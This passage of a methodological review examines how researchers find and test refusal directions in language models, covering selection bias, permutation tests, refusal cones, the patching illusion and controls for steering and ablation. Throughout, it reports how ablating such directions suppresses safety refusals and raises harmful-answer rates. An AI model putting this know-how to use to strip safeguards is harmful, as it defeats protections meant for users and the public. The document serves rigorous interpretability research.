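The same features are still active, but along new directions. If the text contains real information about harm, a random network will preserve some of it. A trained model that does no better than the random network may still contain that information and use it. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point about parts of speech and recommends measuring how much the trained model adds.

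Partly trained checkpoints answer the first objection well. A late pretraining checkpoint already encodes grammar, topics and word meanings, so comparing the chat model with it controls for much more than comparing the chat model with random weights. Matched prompt pairs answer the second objection by removing cues from the text before any network can preserve them. The table shows what each control removes and what can still mislead.

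| Control | What it removes | What can remain |
|---|---|---|
| Same template for both models | Differences in input format | The chat model's learned response to the template |
| Subtracting the shift on harmless prompts | Changes common to all prompts | Changes in how the model represents wording |
| Rewording the test prompts | Vocabulary shared with the training prompts | Sentence form, length and style |
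| Matched prompt pairs | Sentence form and most of the wording | The particular words that make a request harmful |
| Random weights | Whatever the text and architecture provide without training | Everything that training improves, including general language ability |
| Partly trained checkpoint | General abilities learned up to that point | Later changes unrelated to safety |

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also suggests randomly rotating the activations. Rotation can test claims about individual neurons but not about rank, because it leaves every singular value and cosine unchanged.

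Partly trained checkpoints and matched pairs would be most informative if used together. Maruyama and Pace used matched prompts only for testing and derived their directions from a contrast between BeaverTails and Alpaca. A stronger study would also build each category's direction from its own matched pairs and repeat the measurement at every checkpoint. If the categories shared one direction in the chat model but not in the untrained network or the base model, neither sentence form nor general language learning would be likely to explain it.

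## Does choosing the best layer or direction inflate the result?

Even with well-matched prompts, a researcher can get a misleading result by trying many layers, token positions or directions and reporting the one that works best. Noise affects every score and has usually raised the highest one, so that choice will tend to score lower on new prompts.

### The best of 160 useless directions

Llama-3 8B has 32 layers. Computing a difference in means at each layer and at five token positions gives 160 candidate directions. Suppose that none of them has any effect, and that their measured effects are independent, normally distributed noise. If $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable, the largest of $N$ measured effects lies on average $\kappa_N$ standard errors above zero, where

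$$\kappa_N = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,N\,\phi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{N-1}\,dx$$

With 160 candidates, the expected maximum is about 2.7 standard errors above the mean. If every candidate has a true success rate of 50% and the researcher tests each on 32 prompts, the standard error is 8.8 percentage points, so the best candidate will typically score nearly 75%. The expected maximum grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 2.1 standard errors for 32 candidates to 3.0 for 400, the number in an 80-layer model.

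Scores from neighbouring layers are correlated, which makes the inflation smaller. If every pair of candidates had a correlation of $\rho$, the expected maximum would be $\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\kappa_N$. For 160 candidates, that is 1.9 at a correlation of 0.5, equivalent to 21 independent candidates, and 0.84 at a correlation of 0.9, equivalent to three. Real correlations vary from pair to pair, so simulation is more reliable. The researcher can subtract each candidate's average from its scores on individual prompts, resample the prompts with replacement, using the same sample for every candidate, and record the highest average. The average of these maxima over many repeats estimates the inflation for that set of candidates.

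When some candidates really are better than others, part of the winner's lead is genuine. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the rest. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the measured effects and $h^2$ is the share of their variance that comes from true differences, the best candidate's measured effect exceeds its true effect by an average of

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_N$$

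With 160 candidates and a standard deviation of 10 points, choosing the best one inflates the result by 27 points if all the variation is noise and by 2.7 points if 90% of it is real. *Valuing Winners* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated experiments. The bias was largest when samples were small and options were nearly tied, and there was little bias when one option was clearly better.

*Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) measured how much choosing the best layer on test data inflates scores in networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. Choosing it on validation data instead lowered the reported peak score by 0.034 on average and by as much as 0.191. In 9 of 36 comparisons, an intermediate layer seemed to beat the final one only because the researchers had picked it on the test data. In 11 others, the intermediate layer still did better when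 they picked it on validation data. The largest of these 11 advantages also appeared in a network with random weights, so training could not explain it.

### How the 2024 refusal study chose its direction

Arditi and colleagues compared 160 such candidates for Llama-3 8B on a small set of validation prompts. Generating full replies would have been slow, so they measured the log-odds that a reply would begin with a word typical of the model's refusals.

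The researchers gave each candidate three scores: the refusal log-odds on harmful prompts under ablation, the same log-odds on harmless prompts under steering, and the KL divergence between the model's predictions on harmless prompts with and without ablation, which measures side effects. They discarded candidates that failed to induce refusal or had large side effects. They also excluded the final layers, where a direction might work only by blocking the words that open a refusal. From the remaining candidates, they chose the one with the lowest refusal score under ablation.

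They then tested the chosen direction on new prompts. The sets used for estimation, selection and testing shared no instructions, and the harmful prompts in each set came from different collections. The study's main conclusions, that ablation prevents refusal and steering causes it, therefore rest on held-out data.

The effects are also too large for selection to explain. In Llama-3 8B, ablation lowered the refusal score by 0.94. A score from 100 prompts has a standard error of at most 0.05. Even if the researchers had used the test prompts to choose among 160 directions that had no effect, noise would have made the best one appear to lower the score by only about 0.13.

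The validation scores of the winning directions are less reliable. A candidate that narrowly passes a filter may have passed by luck, and its side effects will tend to be larger on new data. Arditi and colleagues therefore needed separate tests of general ability. In these tests, Qwen 7B lost about six points in school mathematics, although its direction had passed the filter.

Small differences between directions are also unreliable. Suppose 20 directions all leave a true refusal rate of 10%. On 100 prompts, the best will score about 5% on average, half the rate of a typical direction. The choice of layer is unreliable for the same reason. The selected layer ranged from about a quarter of the way through one model to more than three quarters of the way through another, but chance could have decided between layers with nearly equal scores. Repeating the search on resampled prompts would show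 how stable the choice of layer is.

Nor can the search show that only one direction controls refusal, because it keeps a single winner however many candidates would have worked.

### Circular analysis in neuroscience

Neuroscientists had a similar debate about brain scans, which measure activity at roughly 100,000 locations. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience*, Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues criticised "double dipping", which means using the same data to select locations and to measure effects there. They checked all 134 brain-imaging papers that five leading journals published in 2008. At least 57 contained such an analysis, though their main claims did not necessarily depend on it.

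One of their examples shows that splitting the data after selection doesn't prevent inflated results. They used all the scans to select locations that responded differently to different conditions, then divided the scans into training and test halves. A simple classifier could apparently tell, with over 90% accuracy, both what kind of object people were looking at and which question they were answering about it. The same analysis gave equally good results on random numbers. When the researchers selected locations without the test data, accuracy for the question fell to chance, while accuracy for the kind of object fell to about 75% but remained significant.

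Researchers studying harmfulness would make the same mistake if they chose a layer using all their prompts and then split those prompts to train and test a probe.

Selection can also distort a real effect. Kriegeskorte and colleagues simulated a brain region that responded equally to conditions A and B and not at all to D. They selected locations where A exceeded D, then compared A with B in the same data. The response to A was significantly stronger in 20 of 100 simulations, when about five would be expected by chance. Similarly, a researcher who picks the layer where violent requests differ most from harmless ones may find that violence is represented more strongly there than fraud, even if the model treats them alike. The two categories would then seem to need separate explanations.

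### Other choices that bias a dimension count

Choosing which result to report can raise or lower a dimension count. Nakamura's template-matched ranks for Qwen differed almost tenfold between layers, so reporting only the lowest would make the change look far more compact than it is. Choosing the threshold after seeing the singular values also lets researchers get a higher or lower rank. Shah and colleagues avoided much of this problem by showing the effective rank at every layer and at a range of thresholds.

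Choosing the number of directions that steers best tends to overstate the dimension. If sets of one, two, three, four and five directions all work equally well and their errors are independent, the best-scoring set will contain more than one direction four times out of five. Choosing the smallest set that is not significantly worse than the best tends to understate it. If one direction truly succeeds 80% of the time and five succeed 90%, testing each on 32 separate prompts gives a difference with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. The researcher would usually miss the difference and report one dimension.

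Arditi and colleagues used the refusal log-odds to drop harmful prompts that a model seemed likely to answer and harmless prompts that it seemed likely to refuse. This filtering makes sense for studying refusal, but it can make a meaningless disturbance seem to suppress refusal. Suppose a model refuses 100 of 200 borderline prompts, and a disturbance reverses 10% of its decisions in each direction. The model still refuses 100 prompts in total, but only 90 of the 100 it originally refused, so a test using only those 100 would show a drop. Ablating random directions on the same prompts would reveal this effect. The main ablation test in the 2024 study used all 100 JailbreakBench instructions, so it largely avoids the problem.

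The filter can also lower the apparent dimension. If a model refuses most requests about violence but answers most requests about fraud, the filtered set will be mainly about violence, and its activations will vary less than those for harmful requests in general. After filtering, the model also refuses every remaining harmful prompt and answers every remaining harmless one, so the resulting direction could represent either harm or refusal.

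**Models.** A researcher who tests many models and highlights those with the clearest one-dimensional result selects for noise as well as real differences. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) makes the same point about language model rankings, where the top scores are biased upwards even when every model takes the same held-out test once. Comparing the models on held-out prompts therefore doesn't solve this problem. The researcher has to report every model tested, or measure the highlighted models again on new prompts.

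Arditi and colleagues reported results for 13 models, and some of these show how much the choice of model and system prompt can matter. They edited models to stop them from representing the refusal direction, then tested them with 12 system prompts, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. The average rate of harmful replies was 77% for Qwen 7B, with a standard deviation of 6 points, but 30% for Llama-2 7B, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Reporting only Qwen, or only the most favourable system prompt for Llama, would make the effect of removing a single direction look much more uniform.

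### Repeating the whole search with shuffled labels

A permutation test can account for a search if every shuffle repeats it. For a study of 160 candidate directions, the steps are:

1. Shuffle the labels "harmful" and "harmless", and use the same shuffled labels at every layer and token position.
2. Recompute all 160 directions and apply the same filters and selection rule.
3. Record the score of the winner, whichever layer it comes from.
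4. Repeat many times, and compare the real winner with the shuffled winners.

Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the correlations between candidates, so the researcher does not need to estimate how many are effectively independent. If some layers have much noisier scores than others, they will produce most of the highest scores in the shuffled data and hide real effects in other layers. Standardising each candidate's score by its own null distribution before taking the maximum reduces this problem.

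The original search took about an hour for the largest models, so 99 shuffled searches would take roughly four days, which is manageable. The test corrects for the search but not for differences in wording between the two sets of prompts. A study that reports the lowest effective rank in any layer similarly needs to compare it with the lowest rank in any layer for benign topics.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, used this method to test whether different neural networks represent the same inputs in similar ways. Researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the highest similarity. Deeper networks have more pairs to compare, so their highest similarity tends to be higher even when the networks have nothing in common. In simulations with noise, the highest similarity rose as the number of layers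 grew from 2 to 128. Correcting each pair separately and then taking the maximum still left some inflation.

Gröger and colleagues instead shuffled which inputs corresponded, using the same shuffle for all layers of a network, and took the maximum each time. If $T$ is the real maximum and $\tau$ is the cut-off from the shuffled maxima, their calibrated score for a measure with a maximum of 1 is

$$T_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{T-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

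They applied it to 204 pairs of vision and language models. Calibration reduced the correlation between a common measure of overall similarity and the language model's ability from 0.86 to 0.45. Part of this fall came from correcting a bias that favours networks with longer activation vectors, which is separate from correcting for the search. A measure of whether two networks agree on which inputs are nearest neighbours still had a correlation of about 0.85 after calibration. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) used the same calibration and found that agreement on some larger-scale relationships also remained.

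The same approach works when the number of candidates is hard to count. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, studied the 384 attention heads of a small language model, which are the components that move information between tokens. They searched for heads that made the model's answer depend on how often two symbols appeared in the prompt. They shortlisted 192 heads, narrowed these to 48, and built a set of up to 12 by adding one head at a time. Each step depended on the previous ones, so no simple formula gives the expected maximum.

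Li and colleagues therefore swapped the high-count and low-count labels at random within matched pairs of prompts and reran the entire search 99 times. None of the shuffled searches did as well as the real one, which gives a p-value of 1/100, the lowest possible with 99 shuffles. They could run this test for only one of their four ways of ordering the symbols, because the others did not supply enough distinct pairs. They also note that the result does not prove the mechanism they found is the only one.

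### Separate data and choices made in advance

The simplest remedy is to divide the prompts into three sets: one to estimate the directions, one to choose the layer, rank and threshold, and one to test the final choice. Prompts that share a template or are close variants of each other should stay in the same set. Testing on separate data also works for directions found by optimisation, where the candidates are too numerous to count.

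A researcher with few prompts can use *nested cross-validation*. The researcher sets aside one part of the data for testing, makes every choice using the rest, and repeats the process with each part in turn. Different rounds may select different layers, so the average score measures the whole procedure rather than one particular direction. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) used a simpler version, choosing among 32 layers by cross-validation within the training data and testing its probes on separate datasets.

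In *Beyond Accuracy*, Punglia, Telwadkar and colleagues (2026) tried to improve a model's mathematics in eleven languages by weakening activation components associated with language in its middle layers and strengthening them in its later ones. Only three of 37 configurations increased the share of answers that were both correct and in the requested language. The best one adjusted a single direction in each of these layers and raised that share from 62.6% to 64.2%. The researchers chose and scored it on the same benchmark, and they say the gain needs to be confirmed on held-out data. Correcting the p-value for 37 comparisons would not remove the selection bias from the 1.6-point estimate. The success of a one-dimensional intervention also does not show that language is one-dimensional in the model. In separate tests, new probes still identified the language almost perfectly after the researchers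 had removed ten or more directions.

Researchers can also fix the token position, layer range, centring, threshold, prompt filter and list of models before they see the results. If they don't know enough to fix a choice, they can report the results for every reasonable option, such as the effective rank at every layer. A test set protects against selection only while its results do not influence the analysis. If researchers change the layer or threshold because of a disappointing test score, that set becomes validation data, and they need new prompts to test the new choice.

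## Can steering and ablation show how many directions a model uses?

Singular values measure how much activations vary along each direction, but activations can vary a lot along a direction that has little or no effect on the model's output. Nakamura's largest components, for example, were not always the most influential. Steering and ablation change the activations directly, so the researcher can see how the output changes. If one direction reliably switches refusal on and off, that direction is enough to control refusal. But other directions might work just as well, and the model might not use any of them when nobody intervenes.

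### Why many directions can work

Suppose harmful prompts produce the activation (2, 2), harmless prompts produce (0, 0), and the model refuses whenever the two coordinates add up to more than 3. Ablating (1, 0) from the harmful activation leaves (0, 2), so the model answers. Ablating (0, 1), or any direction between the two, also makes the model answer. Adding 4 units of any of these directions to the harmless activation makes the model refuse. A researcher would find two perpendicular directions that each pass the ablation and steering tests, even though the model's decision depends only on the sum of the coordinates, which is a single number.

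More generally, let the decision depend on a score $w\cdot x$, where $x$ is the activation and the unit vector $w$ is the readout direction. For a unit vector $b$, adding $\alpha$ units of $b$ and ablating $b$ change the score by

$$\Delta_{\text{steer}} = \alpha\,(b\cdot w), \qquad \Delta_{\text{ablate}} = -(b\cdot x)(b\cdot w)$$

The effect of ablating $b$ is the product of how far the activation extends along $b$ ($b\cdot x$) and how strongly later layers respond to $b$. Singular values reflect only $b\cdot x$. Each of $n$ perpendicular directions can have a cosine of $1/\sqrt n$ with $w$, so all of them can steer the model. If the activation lies along $w$, ablating one of them removes $1/n$ of the score.

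A failed ablation is ambiguous too. If the model refused whenever either coordinate exceeded 1, ablating (1, 0) or (0, 1) alone would leave the refusal in place, even though the model uses both directions.

### Refusal cones

Wollschläger and colleagues found refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They adjusted a random vector until removing it made the model answer harmful prompts, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and removing it barely changed replies to harmless prompts. These directions controlled refusal about as well as the difference in means, and on average they did about 40% less damage to accuracy on TruthfulQA. The difference in means therefore seems to contain components that refusal does not need.

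They then searched for whole regions of working directions. A refusal cone with perpendicular unit vectors $b_1,\dots,b_n$ as its edges is the set

$$\Big\{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0\Big\}$$

without the zero vector. Negative weights are not allowed because the opposite of a refusal direction would tend to have the opposite effect. To test each cone, they ablated 256 directions drawn at random from it. They found cones of up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, which came from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. As the number of dimensions grew, the weakest directions in a cone became much less effective, and in the Qwen2.5 family this happened sooner in smaller models. Wollschläger and colleagues suggest that larger models have room for more refusal directions, since the residual stream has 5,120 entries in the largest Qwen model and 1,536 in the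 smallest.

A single readout direction could produce much of this pattern. Each extra dimension lowers the highest cosine with $w$ that all the edges can reach at once, so the weakest directions must get weaker. Wollschläger and colleagues also note that the edges tend to fail first, which is what we would expect from a single readout direction. The cones show that many directions can control refusal, without establishing that refusal depends on several separate quantities.

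### Orthogonal is not the same as independent

Two perpendicular directions might still act through the same mechanism. Wollschläger and colleagues searched for a refusal direction perpendicular to the difference-in-means direction, then ablated each direction and measured the other on 128 harmful prompts. Ablating either one reduced the other in later layers, so the layers in between had evidently mixed them.

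This led to a stricter criterion, *representational independence*. Let $x^{(l)}$ be the normal activation at layer $l$, and $x^{(l)}_{-\mu}$ the activation when the researcher has been ablating $\mu$ from the start. Directions $\lambda$ and $\mu$ are representationally independent if, at every layer considered,

$$\cos\big(x^{(l)},\lambda\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\mu},\lambda\big) \quad\text{and}\quad \cos\big(x^{(l)},\mu\big) = \cos\big(x^{(l)}_{-\lambda},\mu\big)$$

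They added a penalty for violating these equations and found several refusal directions that were approximately independent of the difference in means and of each other. Each new direction had a weaker effect than the last, but all did much better than random vectors. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of these directions together suppressed more refusals, and removing four or more suppressed more than removing the difference in means. Combining differences in means from several layers did not help.

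Wollschläger and colleagues conclude that several independent mechanisms drive refusal. The independence test rules out one simple alternative, in which a second direction works only by weakening the first in a later layer. It does not rule out a common readout. In the model that adds two coordinates, removing one leaves the other unchanged, and removing both lowers the sum further than removing one. If the activation also has many other coordinates, so that removing one hardly changes its length, the two directions would pass the test even though the model adds their coordinates together.

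The search method also limits what we can conclude from the directions. The researchers trained all of them toward the same target replies, which they had generated by intervening along the difference in means. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that shared targets may prevent the method from finding fully distinct mechanisms. Results varied so much between runs that the researchers trained five candidates for each independent direction and kept the one that did best on validation prompts. They did no comparable search for the random vectors.

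### The subspace-patching illusion

An optimiser can adjust thousands of numbers, and it may find a direction that changes the output without finding anything the model normally uses. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how this can happen with *activation patching*, which copies part of an activation from one input to another. To patch from input A into input B along a unit vector $v$, the researcher computes

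$$x_B' = x_B + (v\cdot x_A - v\cdot x_B)\,v$$

Their smallest example is a network with three hidden units. An input $x$ gives the hidden activation $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals $x$. The first unit is *disconnected*, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is *dormant*, because it could affect the output but is always zero. Only the third unit passes the input on to the output.

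Suppose the inputs are 5 for A and 1 for B. Patching only the first unit or only the second leaves B's output at 1. Patching along their combined direction, $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, changes B's activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1) and its output to 5, the same as A's. This happens because the disconnected unit differs between the inputs, and patching along the combined direction uses that difference to change the dormant unit, which affects the output. The patch works even though its direction is perpendicular to the unit that normally carries the signal.

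Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small, an early language model. The model had to complete sentences that introduce two people and then repeat one of the names. If the people are Mary and John, and John hands over some milk, the missing last word is "Mary". Earlier work had shown that certain attention heads pass the position of the repeated name to later heads, and that the MLP block in between contributes almost nothing. They optimised one direction in that MLP block and another in the residual stream, and measured how much patching along each one reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction above 100% means that the model on average prefers the wrong name.

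| What the patch replaced | Reduction in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0% |
| Optimised MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Optimised residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction, disconnected part removed | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Patching the MLP direction had a far larger effect than patching the whole MLP activation that contains it, which is a strong warning sign of the illusion. An MLP block in this model has 3,072 hidden entries but writes only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least three quarters of its hidden dimensions are disconnected from its output. The residual-stream direction kept most of its effect after the same correction, and Makelov and colleagues argue that patching in the residual stream is less prone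 to the illusion.

### The reply, and an arithmetical problem

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary along directions that later layers ignore, so a faithful direction may well have a disconnected part. They try to show this with the three-unit network, whose third unit carries the signal and corresponds to the direction (0, 0, 1). Removing the disconnected part of that direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along this vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. The test would therefore reject the one direction that everyone agrees is genuine.

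But this calculation leaves the remaining vector at its shortened length, whereas the patching formula requires a unit vector. Rescaling the vector makes the output exactly 5, so the genuine direction passes. Wu and colleagues state that rescaling would make the discrepancy larger, which is incorrect for this example. But the misleading direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ also passes after rescaling, because a network with one output has only one connected direction. The example doesn't show whether the test works in larger networks.

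Wu and colleagues' objections to the experiments are stronger. The first experiment flipped only 4.2% of answers in a model that solves the task over 90% of the time, which seems to them like a failure to find anything. They add that the preference measure can change by half while behaviour stays the same, for example when the probability of the correct name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that three components with such an effect could together reverse the answer. In a second experiment, on factual knowledge, they fitted each direction to a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction will overfit, and that researchers should fit it to many examples and test it on others.

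The two groups largely agree on the measurements. When Wu and colleagues repeated the name experiment, the residual-stream direction flipped about 70% of answers and the MLP direction about 4%.

### What null does an optimised direction need?

Refusal researchers usually work in the residual stream and use ablation, but the same problem can arise there. Suppose the three coordinates of an activation are question form, a dormant coordinate, and the signal that normally causes refusal. Harmful questions give (4, 0, 2), harmless commands give (0, 0, 0), and the model refuses if the last two coordinates add up to more than 1.

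Ablating $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ turns the harmful activation into (2, −2, 2). The last two coordinates now add to 0, so the model answers. Ablation leaves harmless commands unchanged, and adding 3 units of the direction to them makes the model refuse. The direction therefore meets all three aims of an optimised search, even though it has nothing in common with the normal refusal signal. Testing harmful commands, at (0, 0, 2), would reveal this, because ablation would leave them unchanged and the model would still refuse.

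Nobody has shown that refusal cones contain directions of this kind. Wollschläger and colleagues found that their single optimised directions also worked on two other collections of harmful prompts, which is evidence that the directions don't depend on one narrow cue. They also optimised text that moved activations along one of the independent directions when added to harmful prompts, but ordinary prompts might not do so in the same way.

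Comparing an optimised direction with random vectors is too easy a test. A better null repeats the whole optimisation, including every restart and selection step, where there is nothing to find. Researchers could shuffle which prompts the search should make the model answer and which it should make the model refuse, then measure success on new prompts. For testing whether there are several mechanisms, a more relevant null is a network with exactly one. Researchers could train a small network whose refusals depend on a single known score and see how many dimensions the cone search finds in it. If the search also found five dimensions there, a five-dimensional cone in a language model would not be evidence of five mechanisms.

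### Steering dimensionality

In their 2026 work on refusal, Wang and colleagues ask how many directions control requires. Let $S_{\text{add}}(k)$ be the share of coherent refusals when the researcher steers harmless prompts with $k$ directions, and $S_{\text{abl}}(k)$ the share of coherent replies without refusal when the researcher ablates them. For a behaviour with steering dimensionality $t$, both scores should satisfy

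$$S(k+1) \ge S(k) \ \text{ for } k<t, \qquad S(k)\approx S(t)\ \text{ for } k\ge t$$

Levelling off is not enough, since a method that never works also gives a flat curve. Control must also be reliable at $t$.

The researchers tested one, two, three and five directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. They extracted the directions from 200 difference vectors with K-means, principal component analysis (PCA) or an uncentred singular value decomposition. For refusals caused by safety training, one direction gave nearly all the control that five did. All three methods worked on Qwen, but only K-means and the uncentred decomposition worked well on Llama. Centring may explain why PCA did worse on Llama, because it removes the average difference, which is exactly what K-means with one cluster returns. PCA's success on Qwen suggests that a direction other than the average can also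 control refusal.

The models behaved differently when an instruction told them to refuse every request. On Llama, steering improved with up to about three K-means directions, but ablation did not work even with five. On Qwen, ablation changed the refusals but also damaged the replies, which became less coherent at three and five directions. Because incoherent replies count as failures, the score can fall as more directions are used, even if the added directions affect refusal.

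The failure shows that these five directions were insufficient, but not that instructed refusal has more than five dimensions. A better-chosen single direction might still have worked. For safety refusals, the researchers compared harmful with harmless prompts before the model replied. For general refusals, they compared refusing with cooperative replies to the same question and recorded the activation at the end of the reply, so the general refusal vectors may represent having just refused more than being about to refuse. The researchers also tuned steering on validation data but used one default range of layers for ablation.

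The small test sets add uncertainty. Each had 50 items with three sampled replies per item, and replies to the same prompt are not independent. With a true success rate of 90% and one reply per item, two separate sets of 50 could easily differ by up to 12 percentage points by chance. Using the same items for every rank reduces this error, but small gains from extra directions could still go unnoticed. With separate samples, it takes about 200 prompts per condition to detect a rise from 80% to 90% four times out of five. Wang and colleagues also do not report a comparison with random subspaces of the same rank, which would help show whether the loss of coherence was specific to the extracted directions.

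### Components that stop refusals but do not cause them

The requirement that both steering and ablation work also matters for other subspace studies. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (Winninger, 2026) trains a nonlinear classifier to distinguish harmful prompts from matched harmless ones, then selects the directions along which the classifier's output changes fastest. On the same laptop, this takes seconds, while optimising a cone takes hours.

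In the smallest Qwen3 model, ablating one direction removed most refusals. In the 8-billion-parameter model, it led to harmful answers on only 20% of harmful requests, compared with 62% for three directions and 73% for five. Winninger interprets this as evidence that larger models encode refusal in more dimensions. But the count depends on the method, since three directions from an optimised cone reached only 28% on the same model. In the 14-billion-parameter model, even five directions from the new method reached only 19%, so its refusals may need more directions or depend on something these methods miss.

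Steering gave different results. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the first direction caused refusals of harmless requests. The second caused some refusals but soon made the output nonsensical. The third and fourth had effects small enough to be noise, and the fifth had none. Winninger says the reason is unclear and could be an implementation error.

A single direction, estimated imperfectly, could produce this asymmetry. Suppose the true refusal direction has a cosine of 0.8 with the first component and 0.5 with the second. Ablating the first leaves 36% of the true direction's squared length, and ablating both leaves 11%, so the second component improves ablation. But steering with the second alone has only half the effect of steering with the true direction at the same strength, and the rest of that vector may disturb the model in other ways. Ablating a later component can therefore help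 suppress refusals even if that component doesn't represent a second mechanism.

Measuring the outcome was also difficult. The two language models Winninger used as judges agreed on 84% of replies. A reply may accept a harmful request but contain nothing useful, so the apparent number of dimensions can depend on whether the researcher counts refusals or harmful content.

### Different vectors, the same first word

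*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) studies how models either refuse to answer a factual question or make up an answer. These refusals concern missing knowledge, not safety. For Qwen3-1.7B, it compares a probe direction, a feature from a sparse autoencoder, and a vector optimised to produce the first word of a refusal. The three were 50 to 81 degrees apart.

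All three vectors could make most invented answers begin like a refusal, usually with "As", as in "As of my knowledge cutoff". Only about a third of the replies became full refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Forcing the model to start with the same word, without changing its activations, also led to refusals about a third of the time. The vectors apparently worked mainly by changing the first word, after which the model continued much as it would have from that word without them.

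The probe and the autoencoder feature were 81 degrees apart, with a cosine of about 0.16, but both could still act through the same readout direction. Each could be 40.5 degrees from that direction and have 76% of the effect of steering along it directly. The angle between them is therefore not evidence of different refusal mechanisms.

Kazei's comparisons also separate the two factors in the ablation formula. Directions computed from differences between the groups of prompts had cosines of 0.33 to 0.59 with each other. The autoencoder feature and the optimised vector, which are both closely tied to the output, had a cosine of 0.64. Cosines between the two families were only 0.09 to 0.27. One probe separated the groups as well as any other direction but had the weakest effect on the output. A direction that describes how activations differ can therefore be far from the direction that most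 affects later computation.

In this study, a first-word score would have suggested almost complete control, but full replies showed much less. Arditi and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their direction on full replies, although they used a first-word score to select it.

In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three causes of abstention: ambiguous questions, questions about fictional entities and harmful requests. Steering Qwen3-4B with the direction for one cause changed how often it declined to answer prompts of the other two kinds. They take this as evidence of a common component. The category directions of Joad and colleagues similarly acted as one control. Itai and colleagues also found stronger effects when the two sides of each contrast shared a sentence template than when they came from separate datasets. Part of that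 advantage may arise because all the test prompts used the matched format.

### When a random direction is not neutral

A random direction usually has little effect because it barely overlaps with any particular direction. A random $k$-dimensional subspace of a $d$-dimensional space contains, on average, $k/d$ of an activation's squared length, so five random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space contain about 0.12%. Itai and colleagues report that random vectors had no effect in their study, and Winninger found that ablating up to ten random directions did not change the refusal rates of the two largest Qwen3 models. But in the smallest model, ablating random directions raised the rate of harmful answers from 22% to 45%.

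Steering along a random direction can change even a large model's output, because the researcher chooses how much of the direction to add. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, steered stories written by OLMo-3.1-32B along a direction for social events, such as changes in a relationship. They generated 100 stories per condition, with the same random seeds with and without steering. At the second-highest strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. Steering along a random direction of the same length also lowered the share at the two highest strengths.

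Comparing only with unsteered stories would therefore make the decrease look more specific than it was. The intended direction still outperformed the random one in both senses, so general disturbance does not explain the whole result. However, the researchers used only one random direction. Their 100 stories give a fairly precise estimate of its effect but little information about random directions in general.

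In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, Gemma-4-31B showed no such control. At one strength, steering either towards or away from social events lowered their share by 12 to 14 points, and most of the stories degenerated. At higher strengths, none of the steered stories contained recognisable events, and the researchers counted each as having a social share of zero. A random vector of the same length caused no degeneration, so vectors of equal length do not necessarily disturb the model equally. Refusal studies can also mistake degeneration for a steering effect if they count every garbled reply as a suppressed refusal.

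### Controls for an intervention study

Random subspaces should have the same rank as the real one, and some should be drawn from the main components of the activations. Otherwise the real subspace may outperform them only because it contains more of the activations' variation. Intervening on the real and random subspaces should also disturb unrelated outputs equally. Luo and colleagues achieved this by adjusting the strength of steering, but complete ablation has no strength to adjust. For ablation, the researcher can generate many random subspaces and keep those whose removal causes about as much disturbance as removing the real one.

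Directions from shuffled labels or random sign flips are also useful, provided that each draw repeats the full extraction and selection. One or two draws are not enough. Kazei used three random directions and a shuffled-label direction on Qwen3-1.7B, and none had much effect at moderate strengths, though one random direction suppressed some refusals at a high strength. Even if a real direction beats all three random ones, the smallest possible p-value is 1/4. If none of three random directions has an effect, up to 63% of such directions could still have one, at 95% confidence, compared with about 3% if none of 100 does. Confidence intervals should reflect variation between both prompts and random draws, because adding prompts does not make up for having only one random direction.

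To test whether a third direction adds control, the researcher can use it with the first two, then replace it with each of many random directions and compare the results on the same prompts. The researcher should also try replacing it with a new estimate of the first direction, since that could improve ablation without adding a dimension.

The most informative result would be a double dissociation, in which removing one direction stops only one kind of refusal and removing another stops only a different kind. In the model that adds two coordinates, prompts at (4, 1) and (1, 4) would fit this pattern, although both have the same final score. A double dissociation can therefore show that a decision has separate inputs, but the decision itself may still be one-dimensional. Wang and colleagues found that the directions that suppressed safety refusals had little effect on instructed refusals.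 They found no directions that reliably suppressed instructed refusals, so they could not test the other half of the dissociation.

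## Is misalignment caused by fine-tuning low-dimensional?

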